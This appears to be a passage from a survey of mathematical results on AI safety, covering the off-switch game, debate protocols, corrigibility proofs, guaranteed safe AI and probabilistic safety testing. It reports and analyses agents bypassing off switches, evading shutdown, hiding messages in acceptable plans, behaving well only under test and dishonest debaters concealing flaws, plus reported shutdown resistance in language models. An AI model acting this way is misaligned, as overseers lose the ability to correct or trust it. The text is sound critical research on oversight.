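Many regret theorems also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) believe nearly all learning theory makes this assumption. The assumption lets algorithms learn by trying everything, which would be dangerous for a surgical robot. In their example, an agent faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

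Some theorems avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by defining regret relative to the best policy from the agent's current state. Once a wrong action has left the agent in a state where every policy does equally badly, its regret stops growing. For example, a self-driving car accumulates no further regret after it has driven off a cliff.

In the earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the chances for each round. As with the warehouse robot's trips, small risks add up over many rounds, so the total risk has to be small. They proved that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, an algorithm can make both the added risk and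 the rate of questions approach zero.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and the mentor shows it what to do before it acts. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average regret compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. The agent and the mentor are each scored on the states their own actions lead to, so the regret includes the full loss from irreversible mistakes. This makes the bound much more informative about safety than most. Suppose a crash loses one unit of reward for every remaining step, and the agent never does better than the mentor. If the average regret over a million steps is at most 0.03, the chance of a crash in the first half is at most about 6%.

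The bound weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes n numbers, total regret over T steps can grow like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table ignores constant factors.

| Numbers describing a situation | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until average regret is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |
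| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |

If an agent can lose at most 1 per step, the guarantee for inputs of ten numbers is nearly vacuous even after a million steps, and a camera image contains many thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues claim only that this kind of safe learning is possible in principle, and their title includes the need for help. The theorem also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, which depends on how the agent measures similarity. By the usual measures of distance between pictures, a stop sign with misleading stickers is very close to an ordinary one. An agent that misread the sign would still find it familiar, so it would not ask for help.

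## Theorems about oversight and switching off idealised agents

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' theorem asks for help because its designers programmed it to. Other researchers have looked for conditions under which an agent would accept human control because doing so serves its goal. Their theorems are about ideal reasoners, which correctly calculate the expected value of every option and always choose the best. Nobody has shown that a trained network works this way, so these theorems are weakest on the first of the five checks, whether the model matches reality.

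### The off-switch game

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for an exception. In the game, a robot maximises a person's utility, a number measuring how good the outcome is for that person, but is uncertain what that number is. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which gives a utility of 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

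Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and a person who can switch the robot off knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or the robot switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the robot free information, which can't make an ideal reasoner worse off.

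If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 1.2 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 1.2 − 1.6e. Once e passes 25%, this is less than the 0.8 that the robot expects from acting without asking, so it stops waiting. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it stops waiting once the error rate passes about 2.6%. If it is 99% sure, the limit is 0.5%.

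Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it reasonable in some cases for a robot to bypass its off switch. For example, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly confident will also bypass the switch. Designers could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which would strengthen its incentive to wait but make it less useful.

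The theorem also depends on what the person and the robot each know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues showed that giving the person more information can make the robot less inclined to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the theorem also assumes the person is the robot's only source of information about the utility. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about the utility from that source and then decide for itself. Their analysis of human error assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people's mistakes follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and errors, and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

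### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if a programmer makes a mistake under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows the risky action's value. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it calculate 54 instead of −50.

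A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. In 5% of cases this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases gain at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the person does. An off switch that the robot can ignore makes no difference. The robot is still uncertain about the reward, as the off-switch theorem requires, but the true value isn't among the ones it considers.

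Carey then tried several repairs. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the person can get an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and switching off any robot that disobeys. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes robots without the error shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing makes it indifferent to being shut down, so it will avoid the switch for even the slightest gain.

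Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that has verified code and that the robot has no incentive to remove. A software proof could show that the module's code is correct, but not that the robot lacks an incentive to remove it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that already tries to maximise a human's utility. Building such an AI is an open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems usually act as if their goals were settled, so they lack the uncertainty that makes waiting worthwhile. It also acknowledges the rival view that rewarding deference in training could make it stable.

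Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks lead some leading language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test. Such resistance means that developers can't count on models to have the incentive the off-switch theorem describes. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody has shown that these models meet its assumptions.

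### What "provably beneficial" would mean

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, wants AI to be "provably beneficial". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he sketches the kind of theorem he has in mind. It would start from a description of a machine's components, how they connect to each other and the world, and how each one learns. It would then show that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very nearly as valuable to humans as the best that any machine with the same physical and computing resources could achieve. This should hold however intelligent the components become.

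That would be an extremely strong result. Doing nothing is one of the machine's options, so the theorem would make it very unlikely that the machine is much worse than no machine. Russell says researchers are a long way from proving anything like this for really intelligent machines in the real world.

Like Barwise, Russell accepts that a theorem's assumptions need only be close to the truth, but it is hard to know which assumptions about an AI are close enough. For example, theorems usually treat the agent as separate from its surroundings, but a real AI runs on hardware it might be able to alter.

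### Debate and PSPACE

The off-switch theorem requires a person who can tell good actions from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer, a person picks the winner, and each system learns to win. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

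Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. She must say how many there are in each half, and her figures must add up to 26. There are 15 up to 50 and 10 above, so at least one of her figures is wrong, say 11 for the upper half. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After about seven rounds they are down to a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice says is prime. The judge checks that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The same method would take only about 1,000 rounds for all the numbers of up to 300 digits.

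Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. The computation can take far more steps than it uses bits of memory, since even 100 bits can pass through about 10³⁰ different states. One problem in PSPACE is playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves.

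The proof uses the fact that every such problem can take the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means that for the question q there is a statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, so that the final check H succeeds. Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there is") and Bob those marked ∀ ("for every"). If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. The judge only has to compute H, which takes time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very few places in the debate, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

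Perfect play is a strong assumption. To catch Alice's lie about 300-digit numbers, Bob has to count the primes in enormous ranges exactly, which no practical computer could do. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake, but they worry that people may refuse to give up a false belief whatever the debaters show them.

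"AI safety via debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture and identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when those pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a false answer in advance.

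### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that, in debates between people, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent cannot locate. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they had been studying.

One illustration of the problem uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors although nobody has found them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but saying which would be a step towards finding the factors. If the debate continues into ever smaller ranges, the judge will almost always end up checking a range that has no factors.

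An honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one. It may have thousands of necessary steps, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them is probably wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or still holds despite a few errors.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) solve the problem for a limited class of arguments. Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The trick with RSA-2048 then fails, because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation, even against a liar with unlimited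 computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

If people's answers vary, the theorem also assumes that shifting the probability of each human answer by at most one percentage point shifts the probability of the final result by less than K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K², and even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to one disputed question. A tighter proof would presumably need far fewer, but a "constant" number of judgements can still be large. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and it leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

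### Arguments that survive a few errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to allow arguments too long to write out. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where he is wrong, so she can gain very little, and hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

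The drawback is that some honest arguments lose too. The theorem covers an honest Alice only if she can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each sub-claim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ.

The guarantee for Bob holds only on average over many questions. The proof also establishes only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly comparing Bob's estimates with the true answers. Nobody has those answers, so developers can't carry out the construction and would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy. The upper bound on the strategy's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims.

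An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected. In a comment on the announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes was impressed by the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading. That seems right, because "avoiding obfuscation" leaves out the stability condition, although the abstract mentions it.

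*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these weaknesses. In the paper's protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim to debate further. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of 99 papers support her claim, when most do not. She must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of the 99, so if Bob picks one of the papers she cites at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed one. The table shows his chances for three kinds of argument, and how many five-round debates he needs for a 95% chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check.

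| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance per round | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of 99 papers agree | About 4 | 1 in 4 | About 3,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 50 | 1 in 50 | About 900 million |
| A proof needs all of its 99 steps | 99 | 1 in 99 | About 28 billion |

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, relying only on the answers to its queries. This kind of debate is therefore poorly suited to long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate only the rest.

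### A proof of corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. They require that the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from asking, doesn't bring about its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job.

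Nayebi assumes that the agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. In descending order of weight, the scores are for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. If the task score ranges from −10 to 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions in the most favourable case. Waiting scores 1 and acting without permission scores −1, so acting without permission lowers the weighted sum by 86 points. The difference between the worst and best task results is only 20 points.

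Nayebi proved that in a single round, an agent that maximises this weighted sum always waits for permission and tells the truth. This is hardly surprising, since waiting earns by far the most points, but the proof shows how large the weights must be. Because the agent always waits, a person has to approve every action.

Nayebi acknowledges that a corrigible agent can still do harm. The proof that the agent is beneficial on average assumes that the overseer always switches it off when continuing has a worse expected result than stopping, and that being off is not itself harmful on average. The criteria may not be ideal either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that agents never cause a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage such a request.

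The abstract says that the guarantee extends to many rounds and to agents that learn the five scores imperfectly. It describes the learning error by its mean square, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible situation. Such a limit is much harder to achieve because a learned score, like the reward models in the previous section, can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare cases.

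The theorem for many rounds has another condition that severely limits its scope. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and S is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. The third margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and S is always more than 4.5 times that weight, so no choice of weights can meet the condition unless γ is below 0.1. At that level, a reward one step ahead counts less than a tenth as much as one now. An agent that plans a long task needs a much higher γ, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Even when γ is low enough, the bound on the chance of failure over ten rounds includes a factor of more than a billion.

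The single-round theorem applies to a trained language model only if the model chooses its actions by maximising the weighted sum, or comes very close. Training a model on the five scores wouldn't guarantee this. The scores would also have to be accurate, and Nayebi's suggestions for measuring them are rough. One is to measure truthfulness with tests like TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods, but a model could pass such a test and still lie about its own plans. Nayebi calls the remaining work "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization", which understates its difficulty.

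Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the criteria. This doesn't rule out a proof about one particular agent. Similarly, no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, but people can prove that many programs do.

### The case for idealised theorems

The researchers who prove these theorems mostly don't offer them as evidence that a particular AI is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model that stands in for many complicated situations. Irving and colleagues take the PSPACE result as a sign that the limits on debate may come from the AI systems and how well people can train them, not from the human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use theirs to recommend experiments, such as having the estimator express uncertainty instead of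 looking for the flaw.

This defence works best for results about failure. Carey needed only one plausible programming error to show that uncertainty about goals doesn't guarantee obedience. Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that a better protocol will have to use some information about human judgement beyond the answers people give. A positive theorem is less informative about a trained model, because all its assumptions have to hold at once for it to apply.

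Experiments on language models have had mixed results. According to Li and colleagues, several studies provide some evidence that debate helps weaker models judge other models' answers more accurately. These studies used setups inspired by the theory, not the exact protocols. Researchers who trained language models with prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long texts found that it failed, and that the models' small size didn't fully explain the failure. After checking which of the theorem's assumptions the training had violated, they concluded that ordinary training doesn't reliably find the strategies the theorem relies on.

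## Can a whole AI system be proved safe?

Nobody knows how to show that a trained AI meets the assumptions of theorems about ideal reasoners. Some researchers want to avoid the problem by treating the AI's reasoning as unknown and proving that its effects on the world will be acceptable. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough for such a proof to mean much.

### World model, specification and verifier

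*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI manages part of an electricity grid, and the specification requires that one line never carry more than 100 megawatts. In the world model, a town draws between 60 and 90 megawatts through the line. The AI proposes connecting a factory that draws between 5 and 15. The line might then carry 105, so the verifier rejects the plan. If the AI proposes capping the factory at 10, the worst case is exactly 100 and the plan passes. Nobody has to know how the AI came up with the plan. But if a heatwave pushes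 the town's demand to 95, the line may carry 105 megawatts even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
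| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proved limit on the probability of failure, short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least measures how much it has left unchecked. The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser, because it also accepts guarantees that hold only as computing time goes to infinity. Such guarantees may rule out nothing in practice.

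The definition is much stricter about the world model, which should cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. This may be possible for a grid. For an AI that diagnoses diseases, another of the paper's examples, the world model would cover the human body and the environmental factors that affect it.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for attempting such a proof with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but bridge engineers also rely on generous safety margins and inspections, and they don't prove that a bridge will stand.

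### "The only path to controllable AGI"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had made a bolder claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore check a proof from an AI they don't trust and accept it if it is valid. Checking proofs is easy, and one proof checker is only 300 lines of Python.

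Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that will not run any program without a proof that the program obeys the hardware's rules. In their example, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. With provably safe infrastructure, the design software would not release the design without a proof that the virus was harmless, the DNA synthesis machine would not make it, and the drones would not take off. They expect that AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. Most programs on this hardware would not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify.

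Their title calls this the only path to "controllable AGI", but in the abstract they claim only that it is the only path that *guarantees* control. This weaker claim is nearly true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. The claim in the title also requires the premise that, if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit a weakness. That is plausible for computer security, but it is an unproved prediction.

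"Provably impossible" also means impossible according to a model. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, mentions that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. It also proposes proofs about the hardware, but these would depend on a model of the physics.

### Objections from physics and biology

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody will soon have proofs about the physical effects of AI, because proofs apply to systems of symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software.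 On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to only about 40%.

Dickson thinks the threats people worry about most are far harder to model than a landing. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate years of the virus and the body interacting. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take roughly a billion billion times as much computation, even if human cells were that simple.

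A simulation also needs accurate starting conditions. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping a fragment of brain about one millionth the size of the whole, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

AI might speed all this up, but Dickson expected it to help mainly with finding proofs. He thought modelling and specification would stay hard until AI was far more capable than human experts, which would be too late. His last objection was that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine they receive. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all.

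In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a testing tool that about a million programmers use, argued that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. The VNN-COMP results support this, since the transformers in that competition had about 70,000 parameters each.

He accepts that a world model makes it possible to prove something, but thinks the difficulty then becomes showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong and why. He said that provably safe DNA synthesis would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also doubts that replacing neural networks with verified software would work, because the software would be worse at many tasks and people would keep using the networks.

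### Models that are loose but true

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, answers both critics. It mainly argues that a world model has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true, but can be useful without being precise. The grid model is sound if the town always draws between 60 and 90 megawatts, even if it can't predict the exact demand at any moment. This largely answers the objection about starting conditions, because a proof that covers the whole range doesn't need the exact value.

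The co-author applies the same idea to viruses. To prove that a virus can't infect people, scientists would simulate each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the pair could let the virus in, instead of simulating a body. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 human ones, that would take 50,000 small simulations. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. The co-author also concedes that the larger defence system built around it is beyond current capabilities.

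This is a much better proposal than the one Dickson attacked, but it guarantees less. Dickson pointed out that a DNA sequence could do harm without belonging to a virus, for example if inserted into a human cell with gene-editing tools. A gene for a bacterial toxin could be dangerous too. If the simulations were accurate, a machine with this proof would not print viruses that infect human cells. The proof doesn't cover these other dangers, so "provably safe DNA synthesis" would overstate the result.

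Loose models can also lead to very cautious systems. Koopman and colleagues found that the safe distance between two cars ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres depending on road conditions. A model that allows for all those conditions is sound, but a car relying on it would have to stay 727 metres back. Engineers can narrow the range only by measuring the road, and a wrong measurement could make the model unsound.

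A partial solution is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. If the town's demand rises above 90 megawatts, a monitor can disconnect the factory and hand control to a simpler backup program. The verifier only has to prove that the backup could still take over safely if the AI ran for another step or two, which is much easier than proving that the AI is safe indefinitely. But this requires a safe fallback. A car can usually pull over, but there is no fallback once a message has persuaded someone to do something harmful.

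The co-author also considers an AI that hides a message or a trap in an otherwise acceptable plan. If the verifier accepts only a plan that is provably the sole solution, the AI can only give that plan or decline, which is one bit of information. If 1,024 plans are acceptable, its choice among them can carry ten bits. Few practical problems have exactly one good answer, so developers would have to decide how many bits to tolerate.

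The co-author does concede that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The co-author also considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular people do, but thinks it suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The aim is to get useful work from an AI too dangerous to deal with directly, by keeping it behind a verifier. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, provided that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

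### Certainty or a bounded probability

Dickson wrote that the claims would be much more reasonable if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, but he believed that most wanted to prove the failure rate was zero. The co-author replied that this was a false dichotomy, since a theorem can also put a firm upper limit on a probability. Dickson seems right about Tegmark and Omohundro, who describe how to be sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". He is wrong about Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows for a limit on the probability of harm.

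A probabilistic guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that accounts for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan provably meets the specification for n steps according to the model, the plan will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any minute. The guaranteed probability of meeting the specification is then about 87% for a day and 36% for a week. To guarantee 99% for a week, ε must be about one in a million.

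People have to estimate ε by comparing the model with the grid, because no theorem gives its value. To support a figure of one in a million, they would need to compare the two every minute for nearly six years without finding an error. Even then, the minutes wouldn't be independent, since a heatwave lasts for days and six years contain only six summers.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can test the grid model without running a dangerous AI, and can reuse it when they replace the AI. If they tested the AI directly, they would have to start again with every new version.

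They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might propose.

Proving that failure is improbable is also a poor goal when somebody is trying to cause the failure. A DNA machine that wrongly accepts one dangerous order in a million is excellent for random orders, but an attacker may be able to search for an order it accepts, so the proof has to cover every order an attacker could place. Dickson similarly argues that a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen even 1% of the time is much less interesting than one that never does.

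Both sides accept that proofs are about models, so they disagree less about logic than their titles suggest. They disagree about how many important dangers people can model well enough, and whether doing so is a better use of time than studying the dangers directly. The advocates have a good case about grids and software. The critics' doubts look justified about persuasion, disease and the behaviour of whole societies, and the co-author's own list of unsuitable problems overlaps with theirs.

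### Three million trials for one in a million

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is impractical to prove that robots, self-driving cars and other AI systems with physical bodies are safe in every situation. It proposes that researchers instead prove that the failure rate is below a threshold that society accepts, then lower the threshold over time.

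After n independent trials without a failure, people can be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below about 3/n. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, it gets through all n without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

To show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million in total. He et al. mention a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, which would take 30,000 trials without a failure. For aircraft, the threshold is one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing that directly would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

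Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.

The rule also requires trials that resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out, for example, that people who get used to self-driving cars may start driving more aggressively around them. If an AI can recognise tests and behaves well only during them, no number of successful tests shows an upper limit on its failure rate in use.

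Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials, but the simulator is another model that has to be checked. He and colleagues proved that the real failure rate is below the threshold if four numbers add up to less than the threshold: the failure rate in simulation, the statistical error, the error from simulating the machine imperfectly, and the error from simulating its surroundings imperfectly.

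Suppose the threshold is one failure per million trips, and a simulated car completes six million trips without a failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in the simulator is below 0.5 per million. But suppose a police officer directs traffic by hand on one real trip in 10,000, which never happens in the simulator, and the car fails on 5% of those trips. This adds 5 failures per million real trips, five times the threshold, and running more trips in the same simulator would not reveal them.

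He and his colleagues also suggest combining proof with testing, which seems the most useful part of their plan. If engineers can prove that a car never fails in situations that make up 99% of trips, they need to test only the other 1%. To keep the overall failure rate below one in a million, the rate in that 1% must be below one in 10,000, so 30,000 trials without a failure are enough instead of three million. The engineers must still be right that the proof covers 99% of trips, and the trials must be typical of the remaining 1%.

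The paper is a plan for research and doesn't prove any particular system safe. He and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the errors for a complex system is still very difficult. But they describe their approach as almost as feasible as testing in simulation and as reliable as a proof that covers every case. The claim about reliability is overstated, because a bound on the failure rate allows failures.

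### Theorems against proving safety

Some researchers have used mathematics to argue that nobody can prove advanced AI safe. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people. If one could, it would also let us decide whether any harmless program P ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. We would write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so checking it would reveal whether P stops.

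The proof is correct, but like Nayebi's result about corrigibility, it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge pointed out that people might still verify particular systems, or build systems that are easy to verify. For example, Claude's proofs about 239 test programs each include a proof that the program stops on every input under 64 MB.

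A verifier can also return "don't know". The verifier for the grid could reject every plan that it can't prove safe within an hour. It would reject many safe plans, but it would never accept a harmful one if the world model and specification were right. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would work the same way, and whoever wants to run a program would have to find the proof.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues from computational difficulty instead. According to its theorems, safe policies make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible policies, and checking whether a sufficiently expressive system is safe takes exponential time in the worst case. But the same is true of many things engineers build routinely. A circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 15 has 256 possible inputs and gives one of 32 outputs for each. Only one of the 2^1280 ways to assign outputs to inputs is correct addition.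 Engineers can still design that circuit and prove it works, because they don't choose circuits at random.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable in practice. Checking neural networks is NP-complete, yet the verifier α,β-CROWN solved most of the problems in the 2026 competition.

These theorems do give AI developers reason for caution. Engineers design a circuit so that they can prove it correct, whereas developers train a network to perform well and look for a proof afterwards, if at all. Such a network may have no proof of safety short enough for anyone to find. An AI that writes and runs its own programs is even harder to prove safe, because either the proof has to cover every program the AI might write, or a verifier has to check each program before it runs.

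### What researchers have built so far

In a comment under Dickson's essay, Tegmark's co-author reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he predicted that this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, as Anthropic's 180 million lines show. But the large successes so far have been proofs about software, where the model is exact and the specification is fairly simple.

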